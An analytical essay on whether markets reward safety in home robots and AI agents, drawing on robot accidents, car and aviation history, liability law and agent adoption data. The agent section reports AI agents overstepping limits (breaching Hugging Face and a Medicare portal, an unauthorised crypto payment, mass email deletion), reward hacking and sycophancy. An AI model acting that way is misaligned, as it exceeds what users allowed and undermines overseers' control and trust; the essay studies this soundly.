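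The surveys would have suggested much lower demand for driverless taxis. In early 2025 the motoring organisation AAA found that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and only 13% would trust one. Most of those people lived where no driverless taxi operated. Waymo could fill its cars with the willing minority in a few cities, and some nervous people may have changed their minds after a friend took a ride. A survey of people who have never encountered a machine is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sell, although it may help predict who will be slowest to buy it.

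In October 2025, in a case similar to Russell's cat example, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a corner-shop cat popular in its San Francisco neighbourhood. Residents built a shrine, and a member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for local votes on whether to allow driverless cars. Eleven months later, Waymo had its busiest month in California.

KitKat's death differs from Russell's story in important ways. The riders who kept using Waymo hadn't lost their own pet, and everyone knows that cars sometimes kill cats. A robot that cooked the family's cat would be far stranger, and the family would have to decide whether to sleep in the same house as the robot. Still, Russell expected the headline alone to frighten other customers, and the headlines about KitKat didn't frighten Waymo's customers for long.

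*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert panel's view that people build trust in robots gradually and can lose it quickly. The experience of the two taxi companies suggests that people may lose trust in one operator without losing it in the whole technology, at least when they can tell the operators apart.

### A kick in Urumqi

The closest thing to a test with humanoids happened on 1 June 2026, when a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, his mother said he wasn't seriously hurt. The robot was probably a G1 from Unitree, one of the largest makers of humanoids. Nobody has established why it kicked him. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* adds that the mother criticised the staff for responding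 slowly.

In *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊 (2026) describes a crowd of children watching at close range with no barrier. It also reports two earlier accidents. In February 2026, a humanoid robot in a Chengdu shopping centre strayed from its path and knocked over an elderly person. In November 2025, a Unitree robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches.

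The museum's response is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 2. 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reports that the museum officially opened an exhibit with a humanoid one month after the girl was injured. After the accident became national news in August 2026, the museum's operator reported a settlement with the family, and the Unitree shows were still running.

Unitree's sales show no obvious damage either. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the kick in Urumqi, was 665 million yuan, 69.93% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026). The figures in Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) imply growth of about 49% for the first half of the year, so year-over-year growth sped up after the incident. But revenue fell by 8.82% from the second quarter to the third.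 The incident could have contributed to this, as could the timing of large orders. Profit fell by 17% from a year earlier, which Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* attributes to research spending.

We can't learn much about families from any of this, because Unitree's robots go mainly to commercial shows and research, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026). People who rent out dancing robots don't expect their own children to stand in front of them. They can also put up a barrier after an accident, which a family can't do in its kitchen.

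Some buyers want humanoid robots for entertainment, including moves such as high kicks, and need little useful work from them. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand are working. Zhou says most of the others went to buyers who wanted entertainment.

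### Cars sold without seat belts

The car is the strongest historical evidence against premise 2. Americans bought tens of millions of cars without seat belts and showed little interest in belts when carmakers offered them. Nash, the first American carmaker to do so, fitted belts to some of its cars around 1950, and some customers asked dealers to remove them. By 1966 traffic accidents were killing more than 50,000 Americans a year. Congress passed a federal safety law that year, and regulators required belts in new cars from 1968.

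Many people ignored the belts even then. In 1974 regulators required that new cars not start until the people in the front seats had buckled up. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990), a history of the federal programme, recounts the public anger that followed. Congress banned the requirement the same year. Buyers had accepted the danger of the car but rejected the safeguard because it annoyed them every day. In 1983 only about 14% of drivers wore a belt, and New York passed the first state law requiring belt use in 1984.

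A little arithmetic helps to explain their behaviour. In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year, this comes to

$$\frac{5.5}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 10{,}000 = 0.00055 \text{ deaths a year}$$

or one death in about 1,800 years of driving. The national toll was terrible, but most owners would never see their own car kill anyone. Meanwhile the car took them to work every day, and in many places they had no other way to get there.

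People would probably be much less willing to accept home robots with the same death rate. A fleet of 10,000 would kill five or six people a year, and every death would be international news. People would also lose less by going without a robot, since they could still wash their own dishes.

Driver-assistance systems show that novelty and publicity don't always deter buyers, though. The first known American death in a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, occurred in May 2016 and was reported worldwide. The US road-safety regulator later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. The deaths didn't put off enough people to stop Tesla's growth, from about 76,000 cars delivered in 2016 to 1.8 million in 2023. That growth doesn't show that customers thought Autopilot was safe, because many wanted an electric car and might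 have bought one without it. Owners could also tell themselves that they would pay attention where the dead drivers hadn't. That thought is less reassuring when a robot is alone with the children, because the owner isn't there to watch it.

### Why aviation asked for rules

Early passenger aviation supports premise 2 much better. In the years after the First World War, almost anyone in the United States could buy a surplus military plane and sell rides in it without a licence or an inspection. Crashes were common, and many travellers preferred the train.

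*Bonfires to Beacons* (Komons, 1978), a history of early federal aviation policy, describes how aviation leaders pressed for federal regulation because they thought commercial flying couldn't develop without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and improving navigation aids. Companies rarely ask a government to inspect them, so the industry's request is good evidence that it believed fear was keeping customers away.

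The rules also addressed a problem that Russell's argument leaves open, which is that careful companies suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. An airline gained little from spending on maintenance if passengers judged flying by the latest crash. Once every airline had to meet the same standard, careless airlines could do less harm to careful ones.

In March 1931, a wooden-winged Fokker airliner broke up over Kansas, killing eight people, including Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country. The Department of Commerce temporarily grounded that type of plane, and airlines soon moved to all-metal planes. Regulators and passengers both put pressure on the airlines, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from passengers.

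Airlines also tried to seem safer. In 1930 Boeing Air Transport hired nurses as the first stewardesses, partly to calm nervous passengers. This may have increased ticket sales, but it couldn't prevent structural failures.

### When a family would say no

The difference between cars and early airliners becomes clearer if we write down what a buyer weighs up. Suppose that a household expects a robot to do chores worth $V$ a month and to cost $C$ a month. It thinks the chance of a serious accident in any month is $q$, and would count such an accident as a loss of $L$. Its best alternative, such as hiring a cleaner, would leave it better off by $A$ a month. Then it takes the robot if

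$$V - C - qL > A$$

NEO rents for $499 a month. If a family values an hour of its time at $20 and would otherwise do the chores itself, so that $A = 0$, the robot has to save it 25 hours a month to be worth the rent. Suppose it saves 30 hours, for a gain of $101. If the family puts the chance of a serious injury at one in 10,000 a month and counts the injury as a loss of $2 million, the expected loss is $200 a month, which exceeds the gain, so the family refuses the robot. If the same robot saved 60 hours, the gain before counting risk would be $701, and the family would accept the same risk.

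Real families don't do this calculation, and many parents would refuse to put a price on a child's injury. But it helps explain why people often refused to fly in the 1920s and rarely refused to buy cars. A traveller could take the train instead of a plane and lose only some time, while most car owners had no good substitute.

Visible harm raises $q$, and buyers respond to the harm they hear about, which may differ greatly from the true rate. A crash that kills a famous coach influences them more than thousands of ordinary road deaths. $L$ depends heavily on who gets hurt. The museum in Xiangyang continued its shows after a robot injured someone else's daughter, but the parents of an injured child would probably want the robot out of their house the same day.

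On this reasoning, today's home robots are the kind people are most likely to refuse. They would work around the buyer's own children, the family can do without them, and they can't yet do very much. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for the first generation of home robots, although no purchase data confirms it. It would be hard to confirm from sales figures alone, because in this example a robot that saves only 20 hours a month fails to sell even if it is perfectly safe.

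The pressure would also weaken as the robots improved. If a robot cooks, cleans and helps an elderly parent out of bed, a family may depend on it as much as it depends on its car, and may keep the robot even after reading that the same model has hurt a child in another city.

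## Software agents: adoption in spite of known failures

Hardly anyone has had to decide whether to keep a home robot, but tens of millions of people have made a similar decision about AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer. It can read files, send messages, run commands and spend money. Some agent failures become public, and users can usually stop using an agent whenever they like, so agents offer a much larger test of premise 2 than robots yet can.

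### The case that safety sells

Anthropic has long argued that customers reward safety. Its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The same article says that over 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Anthropic's Claude models. An August 2026 Fortune article credits the company's emphasis on safety with assuring corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'.

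Her brother Dario, the chief executive, said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) quoted in February that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". Both siblings could be right, since safety may win some contracts but still cost more than it earns. Anthropic's sales don't show how much safety helped, because Claude models have also been among the best at writing code, and many customers may have bought them for that.

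Surveys of companies seem to support the Amodeis' case. In a fourth-quarter KPMG survey, 80% of leaders called cybersecurity the greatest barrier to their AI goals, up from 68% in the first quarter. EMA's *The State of AI Friction*, published by the data security vendor Protegrity, draws on an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders, 82.9% of whom said that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects. *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 81.6% had deployed AI in a reduced form, for example with less autonomy for agents.

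In other surveys, other obstacles are about as common as security concerns, so we can't tell which one is the bottleneck. Deloitte found that 70% of firms didn't feel they could trust and govern agents, but 72% lacked unified data and 67% found integration too costly. In a survey by the software company Dynatrace, 52% named security, privacy or compliance as a barrier and 51% named technical trouble with managing agents, according to SecurityBrief US.

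CrewAI, which sells agent software, surveyed 500 senior executives and found that security was among their top concerns. Yet 65% said their organisations already used agents, and all 500 planned to expand that use (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Many firms restrict agents rather than refuse them. In a KPMG survey described by Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of firms had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not act alone, and nearly 60% planned to have employees check each output. Companies can do this because they employ people to review software, but households don't, so agents that individuals install for themselves are a closer comparison for home robots.

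### OpenClaw

The programmer Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can clear an inbox or check the user in for a flight. It needs access to the user's accounts and files to do this, so anyone who takes control of it gets that access too.

OpenClaw's security faults became public within weeks of its rise. By 31 January 2026, the security firm Censys had found more than 21,000 installations that strangers could reach over the internet, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. Researchers at Cisco also pointed to reports that the program had leaked access keys. *OpenClaw Went from Viral AI Agent to Security Crisis*, a blog post by the security vendor Admin By Request, reports over 135,000 exposed installations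 by mid-February, many with no login. It also describes a critical flaw that a single click could trigger, and malicious add-ons in the program's marketplace. The two counts may rest on different methods, but exposure doesn't seem to have shrunk while the warnings spread.

People kept installing it. In February, TechCentral.ie reported an estimated 2.3 million downloads in a month and 200,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A star is a bookmark, and one person can download a program several times, so neither figure is a count of users. By 26 August the project had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Its growth had slowed, since it gained slightly fewer stars in the six months after the February warnings than in the three months before them. Fear may have contributed, but so may fading novelty and competition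 from large companies. Fortune (2026) reported that one of those companies, OpenAI, hired Steinberger in mid-February to work on personal agents.

Some technology firms, including Meta, did restrict the use of OpenClaw at work because of security fears, Wired reported in February. That month Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, said an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails from her inbox. She had told it to ask first, but the program lost that instruction when it condensed a long record of its work, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

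Premise 2 is about buyers who *think* a product is unsafe, so OpenClaw's popularity doesn't straightforwardly refute it. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* observes that many users neither consider nor fully understand the risks. Someone who doesn't know that strangers can reach their agent hasn't knowingly accepted that danger. Such users are better evidence against premise 3, that buyers' beliefs track how safe a product is.

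The stronger evidence against premise 2 comes from users who complained when OpenClaw's developers tightened the restrictions on the agent's workspace. These users could compare the same product with more and less protection, and they objected to the added protection, which is close to what Daniela Amodei says nobody does. But GitHub's account doesn't give the number of complaints, and satisfied users rarely write in.

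### Clicking yes

Many agents ask the user for approval before a step such as changing a file, but this safeguard depends on the user's attention. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests.

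Many users turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some had apparently stopped checking every step and instead monitored the agent for problems, which is a sensible way to supervise it as long as they keep monitoring.

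That is getting harder as people delegate more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, analyses the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent. More than 10% of users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. Some individual users hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours, and their share has risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

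These habits would also weaken Russell's proposed safeguard, in which a home robot phones the mother before cooking the family's cat. Suppose a robot asks its owner 20 questions a day, and one in 1,000 concerns something dangerous. The owner would get a dangerous question about once every 50 days, after nearly a thousand harmless ones. A busy parent would notice a question about cooking the cat, but might easily approve a request to move a bottle to a lower shelf.

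### Nineteen incidents and 35 million users

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed its agents' failures in unusual detail, giving its customers reason to worry. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July, it set up a public page for such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports six disclosures in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports another four in October, which brought the total to 19. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that more cases would follow but that none would be as severe as those already public, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026).

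In these cases, models disregarded their instructions or did things their developers hadn't authorised. One made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later.

In June an agent also broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during a test that involved researching medicine spending. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had reached personal details (Mitchell's *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (2026)). The government didn't learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called it "completely unacceptable", though minor in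 its direct effects, and in November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

The published figures show no fall in use. Codex had fewer than a million weekly users in February (董, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*). In early March it had 1.6 million, even as some consumers boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon (Kahn, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*, 2026). The number passed 5 million by 2 June (OpenAI, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*, 2026). On 21 July, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported 10 million users, including those of ChatGPT Work, a new agent for office tasks. By the end of September, the two products had over 35 million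 weekly users (Sina, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026). From 21 July to the end of September, their combined number of users doubled about every 39 days.

Businesses and investors don't seem to have been put off either. Sina reports that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products in September. OpenAI had earlier announced 1 million, but that count covered only paying customers. Palazzolo reports in *Why OpenAI’s DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that in late September the company was planning to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion.

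Such fast growth can hide many refusals. If a million people had quit over the July hack, OpenAI would have reported 35 million users instead of 36 million. The September figure also came only days after the Medicare breach made the news, and before the October disclosures, so it shows little about how users reacted to either.

Customers also had some reason to stay calm, because the wallet payment, the hospital-bed download and the Medicare breach all happened in OpenAI's own research and tests. Someone using Codex to tidy a spreadsheet could see those as a different kind of risk. But the wallet incident involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family and took place on 26 June, two weeks before GPT-5.6's general release. Altman said use of the company's agents then grew 2.5 times in a week. OpenAI didn't discover the incident until September, so people who signed up in July couldn't have taken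 it into account.

### When alignment helped to sell chatbots

Alignment research once had a clear commercial payoff. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue text. When someone asked it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. OpenAI's researchers fixed much of this by having people compare pairs of answers and training a second model to predict their choices. That model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, such that

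$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

The researchers then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The extra training for the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers and later that year used a similar method for ChatGPT.

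This history supports the view that alignment can make a product more useful, as one would expect from Garfinkel's argument about cleaning robots. It gives less support to the idea that safety attracts customers, who mainly got a model that did what they asked. During training, the people comparing answers put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. The resulting model gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but when told to be toxic, it gave more toxic answers than GPT-3 did.

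Training on users' preferences can also make a model less aligned. If people choose a flattering answer over an honest one 60% of the time, the formula gives flattery a score 0.41 higher, and training makes it more common. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update within days, after public criticism. Such criticism can evidently make a company act quickly on visible misalignment, even when its own tests suggest that customers are happy.

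With agents, the link between alignment and usefulness is weaker still. Developers train them heavily on tasks that a program can grade. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in an essay that Forlini quotes, argues that when the grading program misses a cheat, it rewards the agent anyway, which makes cheating more likely next time. An agent can therefore get worse at respecting limits as it gets better at its tasks. As noted earlier, ability and alignment are only weakly related across models, so a company can't count on skilled agents being aligned. But customers dislike agents that fake results, so developers have a reason to fix the cheating that customers notice.

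### An inbox and a kitchen

A robot that drops boiling water on a child may injure the child for life, which is far worse than a software agent deleting someone's inbox. The earlier formula for a household's decision can be used to compare the two risks. Suppose an agent saves its user $100 worth of time a month and costs $20. The user estimates a 1% chance each month of a serious mishap, which they count as a $2,000 loss. The expected loss is then $20 a month, so the agent is worth keeping. If a home robot had the same 1% chance of causing an injury that the family counts as a $2 million loss, the expected loss would be $20,000 a month. To bring that down to $20, the robot would have to be a thousand times less likely to cause such an injury.

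Mistakes are also easier to undo on a computer. Programmers keep old versions of their code, and offices keep backups. In a study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In a kitchen, cutting, pouring and cooking are irreversible, although they usually do no harm, and a robot can't practise on a copy of the meal first.

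Bodily harm is also hard to miss. A parent in the next room would hear a scalded child scream, whereas OpenAI took months to discover three of the four incidents it disclosed in October. People also understand the danger of a hot kettle much better than that of an agent without a login. The popularity of agents is therefore weak evidence that families would tolerate a robot that injures people, but better evidence that they would tolerate smaller losses. A family might accept a broken plate each month from a robot that washes the dishes, much as programmers accept an agent that sometimes spoils a file they can restore.

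Home robots pose much the same privacy risks as software agents because they are also computers connected to the internet. Owners couldn't take back a stolen video the way they could replace a stolen password. The early buyers of NEO accepted remote operators looking into their homes, and many OpenClaw users left their agents open to anyone who found them. If a family left its robot open in the same way, a stranger could watch through its cameras while it kept working normally.

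## Who checks safety when buyers cannot

Serious accidents are rare even with a badly designed robot, so families can find physical danger as hard to notice as a stranger watching through the robot's cameras. Premise 3 allows for this by requiring either that buyers' beliefs reflect how safe a robot is or that somebody other than the buyer enforces safety.

### Two robots that look alike

Suppose a good design seriously injures someone once in a million days of use, and a poor design once in 100,000 days. If $p$ is the daily risk, the chance that a family has at least one such accident in ten years is

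$$1 - (1 - p)^{3650}$$

A family's chance of ever having a serious accident with the robot is about 0.4% with the good design and 3.6% with the poor one. More than 96% of families with the poor design would therefore never have one, and they would recommend the robot to their friends in good faith. A maker with 100,000 robots in homes would expect one or two accidents every two weeks with the good design and 14 with the poor one, so it could quickly tell the designs apart if it collected reports.

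Families can judge some of the danger from the small failures they notice. A robot that drops a plate every week probably handles kettles badly too. But a robot that never drops anything may still mix bleach with ammonia in some situations, and its owners may not find out for years.

The economist George Akerlof analysed markets of this kind in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. When sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't, good products can't fetch a higher price, so their sellers tend to leave the market. Here is an invented example with two robots that do the same chores equally well:

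| | Careful robot | Cheap robot |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $15,000 | $14,000 |
| Expected cost of injuries over its life | $100 | $1,600 |
| Total | $15,100 | $15,600 |

Buyers would choose the careful robot if they knew all these figures, but when they see only the price, they choose the cheaper one, which saves $1,000 and adds $1,500 in injuries. The careful maker can advertise that its robot is safer, but its rival can make the same claim. After losing enough sales, the careful maker has to cut its safety work or close.

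Better information wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some of the people injured are visitors, who have no say in which robot their hosts buy. Suppose buyers know the risks but half the injuries happen to visitors. A buyer who counts only harm to the household compares $15,050 with $14,800 and still picks the cheap robot. The real effect is probably smaller, because most people care about their guests and don't want to be sued by them.

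If the law made each maker pay for every injury its robots caused, the careful robot would cost its maker $500 less overall and could sell for less. This works only if victims can win their claims and the maker can pay. A start-up with little money can go bankrupt after one large judgment, so it has less reason to prevent a $50 million accident than a large company does.

### Lawyers and insurers

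A company that buys robots has people whose job is to ask about safety risks. Chuchu Fan, who studies safe autonomous systems at MIT, writes in Machine Design's *In Robotics Adoption, Safety Is Just as Important as Capability* that legal teams, regulators and insurers won't approve a robot until somebody has understood, quantified and reduced its risks. They want to know whether it reliably obeys hard limits that protect people, and whether its behaviour is predictable. Insurers also need the probability and severity of each kind of failure to set a price.

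Fan points out that hardly any data exist on how robots behave around people over long periods. Robots have rarely worked near people, partly because they weren't safe enough, so nobody has collected the records that would show whether they are safe now. Makers can run robots for thousands of hours to see what goes wrong, but this is expensive and can still miss rare failures.

By a rough calculation, the missing data could add thousands of dollars a year to the cost of insuring a home robot. If 1,000 robots worked in homes for a year and seriously injured nobody, the true rate could still be as high as about three serious injuries per 1,000 robots a year (at 95% confidence). If each injury costs $2 million, a cautious insurer would allow for losses of up to $6,000 per robot a year, about the annual rent for a NEO. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only $200. Until there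 are many more records, insurers may charge too much to cover safe robots or too little to cover dangerous ones.

Insurers can also decline the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for business liability policies that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. These clauses might apply to a robot foundation model, depending on how a court reads them.

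Households usually have liability insurance too, but it may not cover every injury a robot causes. A standard American homeowner's policy generally pays when the owner is legally liable for a visitor's injury, and its usual wording doesn't single out household robots. It generally excludes injuries to people who live in the house, so if a robot scalded two children, the policy might pay for a visiting child but not for the family's own. It might not pay for the visitor either if the owner did nothing wrong and the robot's software was at fault. The visitor's parents would then have to seek compensation from the maker.

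Home insurers could help screen robots for safety. Some already refuse to cover certain dog breeds or charge more for a trampoline. If they did the same for uncertified robots, a family would have a reason to buy a certified one without judging the engineering themselves. This only works if certification reliably shows that a robot is safe, and the standards for home robots are still being written.

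### Standards still in draft

A safety standard is a document in which engineers agree on the hazards a kind of machine poses and how its maker should deal with them. Following one is usually voluntary, but insurers, courts and regulators often use it as a benchmark.

The closest existing standard for a home robot is ISO 13482. The edition published by ISO (2014) covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. A robot that does chores is a mobile servant robot. ISO decided in July 2021 to revise the standard, and voting on a draft closed in October 2024, according to the Serbian standards body's (ISS) page for *naSRPS EN ISO 13482:2025*. In June 2026 the final draft was awaiting formal approval, and the 2014 edition stays in place until its replacement comes out. The revision extends the standard to service robots in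 both personal and commercial use. According to ISO, it bases safety requirements on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people, and adds guidance on functional safety, which means making sure protective functions work when needed.

ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or wheels, is further from completion. An early draft was with the committee for comment in June 2026. Development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should finish around mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot parts and takes part in the drafting.

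Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 won't cover humanoid robots in homes. ISO limits the standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots. ISO 25785-1 also leaves out robots whose travel a person controls entirely, for example by remote control.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for household appliances, is drafting another standard, IEC 63682. The draft, listed in VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), covers the foreseeable hazards of household robots, including mobile ones. The period for objections in Germany closed in July 2026. A humanoid that cooks could therefore fall under both an ISO standard for service robots and an IEC standard for appliances. In a study of humanoid standards, the engineering association IEEE (2025) warned that separate bodies could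 produce fragmented or conflicting requirements.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months, but says the standards are nowhere near ready. Erikk Cass of iMerit told him that humanoids are about a decade behind driverless cars in the systems for learning from unexpected situations and failures. iMerit sells data services, so Cass has an interest in that view, but it fits Fan's point about missing records.

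Industry codes can appear much faster, but they don't come with an inspector who can stop a sale. On 30 June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech unveiled a line of lifelike companion humanoids, which received more than 13,361 pre-orders. Within days, two Chinese industry bodies issued an initiative on the ethics of such robots, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026).

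The United States has no general system for approving a home robot's physical safety before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and makers must tell it about dangerous defects, but these measures mostly matter once the robot is in people's homes.

### What European law requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. A 2023 correction moved the date from 14 January. The Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and deals much more directly with machines that move and make decisions by themselves.

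For a home robot within its scope, the main duties are these:

- The maker must assess the risks before sale, including those from behaviour that the robot is designed to develop later, and reduce them by design where possible.
- A robot that travels autonomously outside an enclosed area must be able to detect people, domestic animals and obstacles that could create a risk.
- Its control system must withstand foreseeable attempts by outsiders to make it dangerous, and a connection to a remote device must not create a hazard.
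- If its behaviour evolves, it must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- The design must take into account the psychological stress that working near the machine may cause, so the law covers part of perceived safety as well as collisions.

For most machines, the maker does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An outside body must take part when a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that detects children and stops the arm could qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that the maker trains in advance and then freezes.

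It is also uncertain whether the Regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. If authorities treat a robot that cooks and cleans as a household appliance, those other rules apply instead. They still require protection for people, domestic animals and property, but in much less detail. The standards bodies' listings differ, with ISS listing the revised ISO 13482 under the Machinery Regulation and VDE describing the IEC draft as part of the standard for household appliances. Which rules apply could determine whether anyone outside the company has to examine a learned safeguard.

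The new Product Liability Directive applies after an accident. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that makers place on the market or put into service after that date. Earlier robots stay under the 1985 rules.

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay when a defect in its product injures someone or damages their private property, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive itself sets no limits on a robot's speed or force. Software counts as a product, so the manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update. It can also be liable for failing to supply a security update that the robot needs to stay safe. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against the importer.

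The injured person doesn't have to be the buyer, so a scalded guest has the same rights as the owner. This addresses the problem in the two-robot example by making the seller pay for harm to bystanders. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard with a neural network. Courts can therefore order the maker to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect if the maker refuses, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. They must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

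The Directive has two gaps that matter for home robots. A maker can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Loss of privacy alone also doesn't count as damage, so a family couldn't claim compensation under the Directive for a stolen video.

### The engineer who sued Figure

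A robot maker's safety staff know its robots best, long before a court or regulator examines them. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure fired him for warning that its robots could badly hurt people.

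Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* sets out many of his allegations. Gruendel says that when he arrived in 2024, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no risk assessments for its robots and no system for reporting incidents. He calculated that in impact tests in July 2025, the Figure 02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator door next to an employee, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep.

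Gruendel received a raise in July and lost his job on 2 September. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025) reports that the official reason was a "change in business direction". A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Figure hadn't yet answered in court when those articles appeared, and no verdict has been reported since, so Gruendel's claims remain allegations.

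Gruendel's allegations about investors bear most directly on premise 3. He says Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan, that they liked it, and that managers weakened it after the funding round closed. He says he warned the managers that this could look fraudulent. He also alleges that managers blocked some safety measures because these would make the robot less impressive to investors. Fan believes an exciting demonstration usually sways investors more than a safety report does.

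If Gruendel is right, investors valued safety but couldn't check whether they were getting it, like the buyers of the two robots. They may have believed in the plan, so Figure's $39 billion valuation in 2025 doesn't show that they were indifferent to safety. If Figure is right, the plan was never a sham, and we can learn little about investors from the case.

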